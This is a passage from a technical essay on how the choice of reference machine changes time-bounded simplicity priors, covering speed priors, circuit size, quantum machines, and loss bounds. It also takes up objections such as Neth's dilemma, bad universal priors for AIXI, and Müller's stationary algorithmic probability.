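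With an overhead of t^k, the further division is by t^(k−1), so the guarantee weakens as running time grows. For the earlier 650-bit program that prints n bits in n² steps, the S_Kt bound on V is about 690 wrong guesses after a million bits. On U, where the interpreter adds 200 bits and squares the running time, the bound is 650 + 200 + 80 = 930. After a trillion bits, the bounds are about 730 on V and 1,010 on U. The gap has grown from 240 to 280, whereas for the Solomonoff prior it would have stayed at 200.

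Both bounds still grow only logarithmically. If all overheads are polynomial, a sequence that one machine can print in polynomial time can be printed in polynomial time on every machine. Filan and colleagues could therefore prove, without specifying the machine, that S_Kt predicts such sequences well. They also didn't need to identify the hypothesis the prior would favour, which depends on the machine.

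Reducing the number of tapes can reverse the order of g and h under S_Fast, even without an instruction made for either hypothesis. On V, doubling the lengths and adding the logarithms of the running times gives 240 for g and 255 for h, so g leads by 15. If running time grows from t to t log t, g still leads by 13.6. If running times are squared, the totals become 280 and 270, and h leads by 10.

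Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argued that large overheads may be avoidable. Developing an idea of the physicist David Deutsch, he considered a machine that can build other machines. Given a program for V, it would build V and pass it the rest of the input, and V would then run at its own speed. This would add a fixed number of steps b, so t steps would become t + b. Since t + b is at most (1 + b)·t, the constant-factor results would apply. Dewey thought such machines were physically possible, but he conceded that no existing computer is flexible enough and that running times on different computers will continue to differ by up to a polynomial for some time.

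Even a fixed overhead could change the ranking of particular hypotheses. If building V takes 2^60 steps, every program that would otherwise run for far fewer steps takes about 2^60 in total. The difference in speed between g and h would then have almost no effect on their Levin costs, which would be 160 and 180, and g would lead by its original 20 bits.

### Programs that print the same sequence forever

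When two programs print the same infinite sequence, a speed prior increasingly favours the one whose running time grows more slowly. Changing the machine can change which program that is.

For example, two different programs can produce the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001. A doubling program starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of everything so far with every bit flipped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. A counting program numbers the positions from zero, writes each number in binary and counts the ones, then prints 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the two programs have the same length.

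On a machine with two work tapes, the doubling program can read from one tape while writing to the other, so it prints n bits in a number of steps proportional to n. The counting program takes about n log₂ n steps because it goes through about log₂ n digits for each bit. On a machine with one work tape, the doubling program's head must move back and forth between the symbols it is copying and the end of the tape, which takes about n² steps. The counting program uses only a short stretch of tape, so it still takes about n log₂ n steps.

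Ignoring constant factors, after a million bits the doubling program has 20 times the weight of the counting program on the two-tape machine, while the counting program has 50,000 times the weight of the doubling program on the one-tape machine. After a trillion bits, the doubling program's advantage on the two-tape machine is about 40, and the counting program's advantage on the one-tape machine is about 25 billion. A counting program that updated its count instead of starting afresh would be faster, but the odds between these two programs would stay the same. Filan and colleagues' theorem implies that the slower program's share of the weight goes to zero on both machines, but which program is slower depends on the machine.

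No observation can settle which program produced the sequence, because both predict every bit correctly. Their relative weight doesn't affect prediction, since their forecasts are identical. Relative weight does matter for identifying which computation produced the data, or when two hypotheses have agreed so far but will disagree later.

### Hard limits

Under a hard limit, the translated program needs the same number of extra bits as before, but it also needs a higher limit. If q prints x within t steps on V, iq prints x within f(t) steps on U, so

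K_U^f(t)(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + c,

where the superscripts f(t) and t are the time limits on the two machines. Li and Vitányi (1990), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, derive a version of this from Hennie and Stearns's simulation, with a limit proportional to t log t on U and only a constant-factor increase in memory. They then drop the machine from their notation, because changes this small don't affect their results. Larger changes do matter. If programs may have at most log₂ n bits, for example, raising the memory limit from n² to n² log n admits strings that the lower limit excludes.

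The same survey describes a similar result for logical depth, a measure due to the physicist Charles Bennett. A string is deep if every program that prints it quickly is much longer than it needs to be. Depth carries over from one machine to another up to a constant number of bits and a polynomial change in running time.

No such theorem holds when both machines have the same time limit. Suppose a 500-bit program on V uses a pseudorandom generator to print a million bits in 2^24 steps, which is also the time limit. On U, with an overhead of t log t, the translated program runs 24 times slower, so it has printed only about 42,000 bits when time runs out. Unless U has a faster way to generate the rest, any program that finishes in time must contain the other 958,000 bits. The slowdown has raised the string's complexity from 500 bits to nearly its full length. It can't go much higher. *On One-way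 Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) notes that K^t never exceeds the string's length by more than a constant, whatever the limit.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) proved in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* that, for every computable time limit, a constant fraction of all compressible strings have no short program that runs within the limit. A built-in instruction like the one for the coin-flip record would cut the time-limited complexity of any such string to a few bits.

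Under a limit of 2^42 steps, g and h both finish on V, and g leads by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. With an overhead of t log t, g needs 2^45.3 steps and gets no weight, while h still finishes easily. No amount of data could then give g any weight, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

Adjusting the limit to the machine solves only part of the problem. If U can take the square of V's time, we could raise the limit on U from 2^42 to 2^84. This would readmit g, but it would also admit some programs that V's limit excludes. For example, a program that takes 2^80 steps on both machines would have no weight on V but would finish in time on U.

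Lu and Oliveira call the slowdown from simulation "inessential" for the results in their survey. This is reasonable for theorems about whether short programs exist within some polynomial time limit, because the theorems still hold with a different polynomial. But the slowdown can matter when comparing two hypotheses under a fixed time limit, because the limit can't be raised to compensate.

### Circuit size

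Circuit size is another measure of complexity under limited resources. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each computing a simple function of its input bits, and its size is the number of gates. Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as a compressed version of a function's truth table, because it can produce any entry of the table on demand. Each gate computes once per input, so size measures both the length of the description and the amount of computation. The set of permitted gates corresponds to the reference machine.

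Changing the gate set multiplies circuit size by at most a constant, as long as each set can compute every function and every gate has a limited number of inputs. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. One NAND gate can replace a NOT gate, two can replace an AND gate, and three can replace an OR gate. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates therefore has a NAND equivalent at most three times as large. Conversely, replacing each NAND gate with an AND gate followed by a NOT gate at most doubles the size.

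A factor of three is a much weaker guarantee than a fixed number of extra gates. Suppose function A takes 1,000 XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, and function B takes 2,000 AND gates. If the gate set doesn't include XOR, each XOR gate has to be replaced with four AND, OR and NOT gates, so A grows to 4,000 gates, unless a smaller circuit exists, and B stays at 2,000. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra gate, A leads by 1,000 bits when the set includes XOR, and B leads by 2,000 bits when it doesn't.

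There is no such constant if gates can have any number of inputs. Goldberg and colleagues discuss threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, and describe circuits made of them as a discrete analogue of neural networks. Replacing a threshold gate that has 10,000 inputs takes at least 9,999 two-input gates, because fewer could not connect all the inputs to one output.

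The choice of gates matters even more when a circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path, is limited. Depth is the circuit's running time if all gates at the same level work simultaneously. By a standard theorem, circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any fixed depth need exponentially many gates to determine whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, even if each gate can have any number of inputs. If parity gates are also allowed, one gate is enough.

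### Quantum machines

If running time doesn't matter, a quantum computer is just another universal machine. In his thesis, *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and the Quantum Turing Machine* (2007), Markus Müller proved that the shortest quantum description of an ordinary string is as long as the shortest classical program for it, up to a constant.

Invariance is harder to prove among quantum machines than among classical ones. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani constructed a universal quantum machine, but it had to receive the number of steps in advance, and writing down that number may take more bits than the program itself. Checking after each step whether the simulated machine has halted doesn't solve the problem, because the simulation is only approximate and the universal machine would therefore also halt only approximately. In *Strongly Universal Quantum Turing Machines and Invariance of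 Kolmogorov Complexity*, Müller constructed a machine that doesn't need the number of steps, which gives an invariance theorem of the usual form.

The difference between classical and quantum machines matters once a prior counts time. If the 2^40 steps of g are a search through 2^40 possibilities, Grover's quantum search algorithm needs only about 2^20 steps. If g stays the same length and h runs no faster, the Levin costs of g and h are 120 and 135, so g leads by 15 bits instead of trailing by 5.

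The gap may be much larger for other problems. Bernstein and Vazirani's machine simulates other quantum machines with polynomial overhead, but the known general methods for doing this on a classical machine take exponential time. If t quantum steps become 2^t classical steps, the logarithm of the running time goes from log₂ t to t, so a program that runs for 1,000 quantum steps may have a time penalty nearly 1,000 bits larger on a classical machine. This is an upper bound, and many quantum programs have much faster classical equivalents. But quantum computers can factor large numbers in polynomial time, and no known classical method can.

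The usual justification for ignoring polynomial overheads is the extended Church–Turing thesis, which Dewey states as the claim that a classical machine with access to random bits can simulate any physically possible computer with polynomial overhead. If quantum computers are a counterexample, even the result that S_Kt predicts the same class of sequences on every machine holds only when the machines being compared are all classical or all quantum.

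## The case that the dependence is small enough to ignore

Many people who work with time-bounded complexity know about this dependence and still treat the choice of machine as a detail. They care about total prediction error, or about theorems that hold up to a polynomial, and changing the machine usually matters little for those purposes. For prediction, *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) puts hard limits on time and memory and still gets an error bound much like Solomonoff's.

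### Induction with limited time and memory

In Bushnaq's setting, a learner receives a series of inputs and predicts a yes-or-no label for each one before seeing the correct label. An unknown program μ determines the probability of each label given its input. The learner starts by giving every T-bit program the same probability, 2^−T. For each input, it runs all the programs, treats their outputs as probabilities for the label, and averages these, weighted by the programs' current probabilities. After seeing the correct label, it updates the programs' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

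This prior favours simple predictors even though every program has the same weight. If a predictor needs only C of the T bits, the other T − C bits can take any values, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs implement it, and it gets at least 2^−C of the prior.

To make the induction computable, Bushnaq limits the machine to s cells of working memory and stops each program after t steps. Call this limited machine M₂. The source μ may need more time than that, so the learner can't always match it. Let μ* be any predictor that does run within the limits. Then, for any number of labels,

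total loss of the learner ≤ C(μ*, M₂) + total loss of μ*,

where C(μ*, M₂) is the length of the shortest program for μ* on M₂, and loss means expected log loss in bits. The proof works as it did for Solomonoff's prior: programs equivalent to μ* hold at least 2^−C of the weight, which costs the learner at most C extra bits. Sterkenburg presents the general version, which applies to any weighted average of predictors. On every sequence, whatever its source, the average loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a predictor with initial weight w.

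Suppose μ* is 650 bits long and loses 0.01 bits more per label than μ does. After a million labels, the learner has lost at most 650 + 10,000 = 10,650 bits more than μ.

Bushnaq wanted a bound that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, as a step towards a similar one for neural networks. Many results in learning theory assume that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. They give no guarantee for a classifier that is trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then used to label animals indoors, whereas his bound covers both kinds of picture.

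### Moving to another machine

Now let M₃ be another limited machine, with s′ cells of memory and t′ steps. M₃ can run μ* through an interpreter for M₂ if

s′ ≥ c_s · s and t′ ≥ c_t · t · log₂ t,

where c_s and c_t are constants that depend on the two machines. The learner's programs must also be long enough to hold the interpreter as well as μ*. Under these conditions,

total loss on M₃ ≤ C(μ*, M₂) + C(M₂, M₃) + total loss of μ*,

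where C(M₂, M₃) is the length of the interpreter. Bushnaq concludes that the change of machine costs only this one extra term, which he calls "typically small" for the machines people would usually consider.

If the interpreter is 200 bits long, the bound on the learner's excess loss in the example rises from 10,650 bits to 10,850. The difference is less than 2 per cent, or 0.0002 bits per label, and it stays at 200 bits however long the data get. Under S_Kt, a polynomial overhead made the difference grow with the data, because running time lowered a program's weight. Here running time does not affect a program's weight unless the program exceeds the time limit, which applies to each prediction separately.

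The spare time required is also modest if the simulation is efficient. If t is 2^40 steps, M₃ needs 40 · c_t times as many. But if M₃ had one work tape and M₂ had several, the overhead could be quadratic. M₃ would then need about 2^40 times as much time, which few learners have to spare.

### Theorems with room for a change of machine

Complexity theorists exclude such slow simulators by definition. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, call a universal machine U time-efficient if for every machine V there is a constant C such that, for every string x and time limit t,

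K_U^(C·t·log t)(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + C.

It is safe to fix one reference machine and measure everything on it, as long as the bounds in each theorem are loose enough to hold after a change of machine.

Their main subject is symmetry of information. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this means that describing two n-bit strings together takes as many bits as describing the first and then the second given the first, up to a multiple of log n. They ask whether the same is true of variants of Levin complexity whose programs can make guesses. For one randomised variant, they prove that when an efficient program generates the pair of strings, symmetry holds with an error of at most c · log n + log k, except with probability 1/k. Moving to another time-efficient machine changes these complexities by at most a multiple of log n, so c and the exceptional pairs can change, but the theorem still holds.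 Moving to a one-tape machine can cause a quadratic slowdown, which might double a string's Levin complexity. That is far more than a multiple of log n, so the theorem would need a separate proof for one-tape machines.

Theorists also choose questions that allow for differences between machines. The survey by Goldberg and colleagues describes two versions of the problem of recognising compressible strings. The exact version, MINKT, is to decide whether K^t(x) is at most s, and its answers depend on the machine. For example, with s = 1,000, the answer for the earlier million-bit pseudorandom string is yes on V, where a 500-bit program prints it just within the time limit. The answer may be no on U, where that program runs out of time.

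The other version, Gap-MINKT, requires a yes if K^t(x) is at most s, and a no if the complexity still exceeds s by a multiple of log n when programs get polynomially more time. In between, either answer is correct. With a 200-bit interpreter, the pseudorandom string has a 700-bit program on U that needs about 24 times the original limit, so it falls in between. An efficient method for Gap-MINKT on U also works for V, with a higher time limit and a slightly wider gap. The choice of machine therefore doesn't affect whether the problem has an efficient solution. The survey's results on learning and cryptography mostly use the gap version.

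Some quantities don't change at all with the reference machine. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) uses one called K_poly, which is defined for infinite sequences. For each polynomial time limit, take the length of the shortest program that outputs the first n symbols within that limit, divide it by n, and take the limit inferior as n grows. K_poly is the greatest lower bound of these rates over all polynomial limits. Changing the machine replaces one polynomial limit with another and adds an interpreter whose length divided by n goes to zero, so K_poly is exactly the same on every machine with polynomial overheads. Replacing the first million symbols of a sequence also leaves K_poly unchanged, so it can't be used to compare finite hypotheses.

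*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) makes a similar point about randomness, using complexity without time limits. An infinite sequence is random if the complexity of its first N bits never falls more than some constant below N. Changing the reference machine can change the smallest such constant, but the same sequences still count as random.

A theorem can survive a change of machine while its numbers become useless. In *Learning with Simulators*, the efficient algorithm's expected number of wrong answers to N questions is at most a multiple of

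d · log N + d · K² · 2^K,

where K is the length of the program that generates the questions within the time limit, and d measures the variety of rules that might determine the answers. If K is 20, the factor K² · 2^K is about 420 million. If a change of machine adds 200 bits, it is about 10^71. On both machines, the proportion of wrong answers goes to zero as N increases, which is the paper's main claim about this algorithm. But on the second machine, the guarantee is empty for any number of questions that anyone could ask. For the slower, exponential-time algorithm, the same 200 bits add only a multiple of 200 · d.

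A few theorems do change with the machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, note that many results remain true if every complexity changes by a bounded amount, but that on some universal machines every string has an even complexity and on others every string has an odd one. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) gives a less trivial example. It studies polynomial-time programs that can look up whether a string is random, meaning that no program shorter than the string prints it. On some universal machines, these lookups let such a program decide whether any given program will ever halt. The paper's main theorem implies that this power depends significantly on the machine. Randomness is defined here by an exact threshold, so changing a string's complexity by one bit can change whether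 it counts as random.

### Whether natural machines are close together

Bushnaq's "typically small" is a judgement about the machines people use. His proof would still hold if the interpreter were a billion bits long. Hutter and others fill this gap by assuming that natural machines have short interpreters for one another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that Turing machines make an "essentially objective measure of simplicity" possible, while acknowledging that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines.

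If the assumption held exactly, it would limit how much the choice of machine could change rankings as well as predictions. For example, if interpreters between natural machines took at most 300 bits in each direction and there were no time penalty, a lead of more than 600 bits on one natural machine would guarantee a lead on all of them.

However, "natural" has no agreed definition. Hutter proposed requiring a short interpreter on a reference machine, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* objects that somebody still has to choose that machine. Requiring short interpreters in both directions doesn't help. Someone could modify every ordinary programming language by adding an instruction that prints the same record of 1,000 coin flips. The modified languages would have short interpreters for one another, because each would already contain the record. They would meet the requirement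 about as well as the ordinary languages do, yet the record would be among the simplest strings in every one of them. We therefore need some reason other than interpreter length to prefer the ordinary languages.

Other requirements haven't settled which machine to use. Bauwens and colleagues consider machines that meet only Kolmogorov's condition, that no other machine gives complexities lower by more than a constant. They prove that also requiring interpreter prefixes leaves the set of possible complexity functions unchanged. Müller's attempt to derive a canonical machine from interpreter lengths failed, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the choice "a big open question". It suggests treating the machines behind its own badly behaved priors as unnatural, which excludes some machines but doesn't establish which of the others are natural.

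For time-bounded priors, natural machines would also need fast interpreters for one another. The definition of a time-efficient machine doesn't guarantee this in practice, because its constant C can be any size. The earlier machine with a special instruction for hypothesis g differed from V by a constant slowdown of 2^30. Both can satisfy the definition, yet they ranked g and h differently.

A defender could reply that nobody proposes using a language with 1,000 coin flips built in, and that the assumption only has to be true of languages people do use. This is reasonable, but it makes the assumption an empirical claim about particular languages, which would have to be checked by measuring their interpreters, including their speed.

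### When there is no time to spare

Even with short interpreters, the bound on M₃ depends on spare time and memory, and Bushnaq says the choice of machine "matters somewhat" for this reason. If M₃ has the same limits as M₂, and μ* uses all the time available on M₂, then M₃ can't finish running μ* through the interpreter. Unless μ* has a faster program written directly for M₃, the bound applies only to some other predictor that fits within the limits.

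If the best one loses 0.05 bits more per label than μ, instead of 0.01, the limit on the learner's excess loss after a million labels rises from 10,650 bits to over 50,000. The difference grows by another 40,000 bits with every further million labels, whereas the change of machine would otherwise have added 200 bits once.

Tight budgets are common. A neural network of a fixed size does roughly the same amount of computation each time it processes an input of a given length, so it can't take 40 times as long to run a predictor that would be easier to express on another machine. A researcher can reasonably ignore the overhead when free to raise the time limit, but not when making a claim about what a particular learner will find within its budget.

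### When hypotheses have agreed so far

The bound also doesn't constrain the ranking of hypotheses that have made the same predictions, because their relative weight doesn't affect the loss until they disagree. For example, if only g and h have matched every label so far, and their weights are 2^−100 and 2^−120 on M₂ but the reverse on M₃, then M₂ favours g by a factor of 2^20 and M₃ favours h by the same factor.

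Now suppose that after a million labels, an input arrives for which g predicts yes and h predicts no. The learner on M₂ is almost certain of yes, and the learner on M₃ is almost certain of no. If the correct label is yes, the learner on M₃ loses 20 bits. This loss is well within the 200 bits that the bound allows for the change of machine, and it averages only 0.00002 bits per label. The learner then drops h and makes no further mistakes of this kind. The choice of machine hardly affected the total error, but it determined the prediction for that input.

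The same problem limits what Bushnaq's bound guarantees for new kinds of input. Suppose μ* predicts every animal picture perfectly and the bound on M₃ is 850 bits. The learner may lose very little on the outdoor pictures, because the hypotheses with the most weight agree about them. The bound then still allows a loss of nearly 850 bits on the indoor pictures. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the bound allows hundreds of wrong guesses in a row as soon as the pictures change. That is a small number of errors over millions of indoor pictures, but the bound doesn't help someone who needs the first few guesses to be right.

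## The case that no argument removes the choice of machine

Critics of simplicity priors mostly accept the bounds on total error. They object that nothing in the theory determines which machine to use, and that attempts to avoid the choice only move it somewhere else. Several of their arguments were made about Solomonoff's prior, so we should check whether each still holds when computing time is limited.

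### Neth's dilemma

Sterkenburg discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Asked why the choice of machine doesn't matter, proponents of Solomonoff induction reply that all Solomonoff priors eventually agree. Asked how anyone could use a prior that no program can compute, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth's point is that they can't give both replies. The argument has four premises:

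1. On any computable source, the Solomonoff priors of different machines converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other.
2. No Solomonoff prior is computable, so a person or an AI system can at best use a computable approximation.
3. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. Two computable priors may give probability zero to different sequences, and then they may never converge.

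The third premise comes from Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable prior, a program can generate an infinite sequence by repeatedly computing the prior's probabilities for the next bit and outputting the less likely one, so the sequence is computable. The prior never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2^−n, which goes to zero as n grows.

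For example, a prior might treat every bit as a fair coin flip. If we break ties by choosing 0, Putnam's construction gives an endless string of zeros. After a million zeros, the coin-flip prior still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while a prior that expects only zeros gives it a probability of 1.

More evidence can even increase the disagreement between two priors. Suppose one gives an event a small probability and the other gives it zero. If the event is real, the evidence will raise the first probability almost to one, while the second stays at zero.

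These examples are extreme, and the argument shows only that convergence is no longer guaranteed, not that any two sensible approximations will diverge. Proponents could restore the guarantee by accepting only approximations that agree on what has probability zero. But they would then rule out some computable sequences in advance, by Putnam's result, and a universal prior was meant to avoid that.

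They could also say that their real prior is the uncomputable one, and that approximations are only a way to estimate its values. Sterkenburg points out that someone who needs a prediction has to stop refining the approximation eventually. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can decide, the prior cannot be reached by computable means after all.

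### Whether the dilemma covers speed priors

Speed priors are computable, so the dilemma seems to apply to them directly. However, Putnam's result is about priors whose probabilities for the next bit add up to 1, and those of S_Kt and S_Fast add up to less. Under S_Kt, for example, all the n-bit strings together have a probability of at most 1/n, because printing n bits takes at least n steps. Rescaling the two probabilities for each bit to add up to 1 leaves the prior computable, so there is a computable sequence on which the rescaled S_Kt never does noticeably better than a coin flip.

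However, that sequence is extremely slow to compute. If a program p prints the sequence's first n bits in t steps, S_Kt gives them a weight of at least 2^−|p|/t. Since the weight at least roughly halves with every bit, t has to be at least about 2^(n−|p|). For a 1,000-bit program, the first 1,100 bits would take at least about 2^100 steps, and each further bit would double that minimum, so nobody will ever observe much of such a sequence.

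Filan and colleagues proved loss bounds that rule out large-scale disagreement on faster sources. In the earlier example of a 650-bit program, the bounds after a million bits were about 690 wrong guesses on one machine and 930 on the other. Two predictors can differ on a bit only if one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most about 1,620 of the million bits. After a trillion bits, the limit is about 1,740. This is weaker than full convergence, because the limit keeps growing and allows occasional disagreements forever. But the proportion of disagreements goes to zero on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, as long as the machines simulate each other with polynomial overhead.

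Proponents can therefore have both computability and a form of convergence if they assume that the source runs in polynomial time. This assumption about the world is substantive, though mild for most data.

The dilemma returns if the learner also has to run in polynomial time, since no polynomial-time program can compute S_Kt, much as no program at all can compute Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a learner uses a faster predictor that takes n² steps to predict the next bit after seeing n bits. A program that runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction can print n bits in about n³ steps. If that program is 10,000 bits long, S_Kt makes at most about 10,060 wrong guesses in the first million bits, while the faster predictor gets all million wrong. Another fast predictor, based on a different machine, might learn this sequence and fail on some other one, so the predictors that fast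 learners can run need not converge.

Hard time limits make permanent disagreement still easier to produce, because even an ordinary source may fit within the limit on one machine but not on the other.

### Agents that never collect the evidence

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it believes, so it can correct a bad prior, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the evidence it would need to do so. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows this for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior over computable environments. Rewards are between 0 and 1.

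Let π be any computable policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. One such policy is to do nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let H be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, H gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ · H + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight.

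While the agent follows π, H and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. Departing from π would earn the agent nothing under H and at most 1 under ξ. If ε is 0.001, the expected reward for departing is at most about 0.001, so an agent that earns an average reward of 1/3 from π will not depart. It will keep following π as long as the expected reward from π stays above ε. In a task that rewards correct predictions, π could be a rule that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would then do worse than random guessing and would never try anything else.

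No amount of data corrects this agent, because it is mistaken only about actions it never takes, on which H and ξ disagree. This doesn't violate any of the theorems about prediction, since AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly.

A second construction, for short stretches of data, uses a machine that reads m extra random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. What the agent observes in those m steps then doesn't depend on what it does, so if only those steps count, all policies are equally good. Prediction has a similar problem, because if a machine has no programs shorter than m bits, the usual error bound allows a wrong guess on each of the first m bits.

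Requiring short interpreters in both directions would exclude this second machine when m is large, because it needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. The requirement would not reliably exclude the first machine, whose prior is ξ′. With ε at 0.001, that machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is "do nothing". So a machine that makes AIXI do nothing forever could be about as close to ordinary machines as they are to each other.

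One possible solution is to change the agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI. In every computable environment, its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

A time penalty would help little. Running H takes as long as running the environment it copies, plus the time to check each action against π. If π is to do nothing, this check is quick, and even doubling the running time would add only one bit to H's penalty under S_Kt. The penalty would keep growing only if π were slow to compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a universal prior that stops AIXItl, a time-bounded version of AIXI, from taking any action.

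### A random walk among machines

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate each other. In the coin-flip example, the contrived machine V can run U's programs with one extra bit, but U needs over 1,000 bits to run V's. If contrived machines are generally hard to simulate, that difficulty could be used to identify them.

Müller turned the idea into a random walk. At each step, a universal machine reads one random bit and from then on treats the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. For example, the walk moves from V to U when V reads a 1. The walk visits only universal machines, so if just one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, averaging over all machines with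 those shares as weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on any one machine.

Unfortunately, no such shares exist. Müller constructed an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M_i reads i bits and becomes an ordinary machine U if they are all zeros. Otherwise it becomes M_(i+1). Each of these machines is universal, because enough zeros will turn it into U. But the chance of leaving the series falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so a walk that starts at M₁ stays in the series forever with probability

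1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · ... ≈ 0.29.

In the long run, the walk's share of time at any particular machine goes to zero.

Renaming strings creates a more general obstacle. Suppose we apply any computable and reversible renaming, such as flipping every bit, to the output of every machine. If C could simulate D with a certain prefix, the renamed C can simulate the renamed D with the same prefix. We therefore can't use interpreter lengths to choose between the original machines and the renamed ones, even though different strings may be simple on each. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but renaming all the outputs gives another set that works just as well.

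In Müller's example, one person describing a gas might list the particles' positions first, and another their velocities. He concludes that all attempts to eliminate the machine-dependent constants must fail. His theorems show this for methods that rely only on how machines simulate one another. They don't exclude a method based on something else, such as which machines are easiest to build, so his broader conclusion is plausible but not proved.

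Limiting computing time doesn't make the method work. The machines in Müller's series only have to check whether some bits are zeros, which is fast. Renaming strings can be fast too. For example, swapping neighbouring strings in a list of all strings takes time proportional to their length, and alternating between two ways of pairing them can move any string arbitrarily far along the list, which is enough for the symmetry argument.

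Picking weights for the machines, without claiming that they are correct, still amounts to choosing a machine. Young proves that a weighted average of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines, with any computable positive weights, is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

### Every predictor has a code in which it prefers simplicity

Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that any predictor can be described as favoring simple hypotheses. If a predictor assigns a sequence x the probability p(x), a standard compression method can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so the sequences to which it assigns the highest probability get the shortest codes.

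A predictor that is always 90 per cent confident that the next bit will differ from the last one can encode a string of 1,000 alternating bits in about 153 bits, but needs about 3,320 bits for a string of 1,000 zeros. For a predictor that is 90 per cent confident that each bit will repeat the last, these lengths are swapped. Both predictors favour what is simple in their own code. If we know only that a learner favours simplicity, and not which code it uses, we know nothing about what it will predict.

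Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's prior succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis, and that simplicity plays no clear part in this success. This is his reply to the possible defence that the prior is special because its code is at most a constant longer than any other computable code. He also presents a theorem that the family of priors stays the same if the random bits fed to the machine come from a biased coin. With a coin that lands on 1 seven times out of ten, a program of ten ones is nearly 5,000 times as likely as a program of ten zeros, though both are 10 bits long. The guarantees about prediction are therefore the same even when a program's length doesn't determine its weight.

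Any predictor we can run is computable, so it has one particular code and lacks this universal property. Sterkenburg concludes that we should ask what kinds of data the predictor's bias suits, and justify the bias on those grounds.

This objection is stronger for time-bounded priors, because besides the machine, we must also choose how many bits of penalty to add for each doubling of running time. S_Kt and S_Fast use different penalties. Their error bounds on polynomial-time sequences both grow only logarithmically, so we can't use those bounds to choose between them.

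### Simplicity realism and other replies

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, but it is too weak to remove the choice of machine. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 0.001 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. The same reasoning works for any threshold, so sufficiently long programs must be improbable on every machine. But a prior could still make some 650-bit programs more likely than any 400-bit program, and only start to favour shorter ones beyond a million bits. If a learner can only represent programs up to a certain length, there are finitely many of them, and the longest could even be the most likely.

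Simplicity realists hold that some things are objectively simpler than others, whatever language we describe them in. If they are right, sufficiently intelligent beings could agree on what is simple, and we could reject reference machines that rank things incorrectly. The view has some appeal because people can agree that an arbitrary exception makes a law of nature less simple without first agreeing on a programming language. Philosophers use notions of naturalness in many other areas without being able to define them, so the lack of a definition of objective simplicity isn't a decisive objection.

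It is hard to find out what the objective facts are, since program length can't settle them without a choice of machine. Human agreement is some evidence, but it might only reflect that our brains evolved in the same world and process information in similar ways. With a time penalty, realists would also have to say which operations objectively count as one step, since adding one fast instruction reversed the order of g and h. Physics determines how long an operation takes on a given processor, but that time varies between processors.

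Some people accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and use the prior anyway. *Law without law* (2017), which derives physics from algorithmic probability, relies on the invariance theorem to justify using any universal machine, but the theorem doesn't determine how two particular hypotheses compare. Others treat the weights as a measure of how much they care about different possible worlds. On that interpretation, no choice of machine is mistaken, but we can no longer use the weights to decide what to expect.

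We could instead choose a machine on which the known laws of physics have short programs, as they seem to have in ordinary programming languages. But we could justify any prediction this way, by choosing a machine that prints it with a one-bit program. To avoid this, we have to use the evidence to constrain the choice of machine before we use the machine to make predictions. The resulting prior would already depend on evidence, but a learner that knows something about the world doesn't need to start from a prior formed without any.

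## The case for measuring simplicity from what the learner already has

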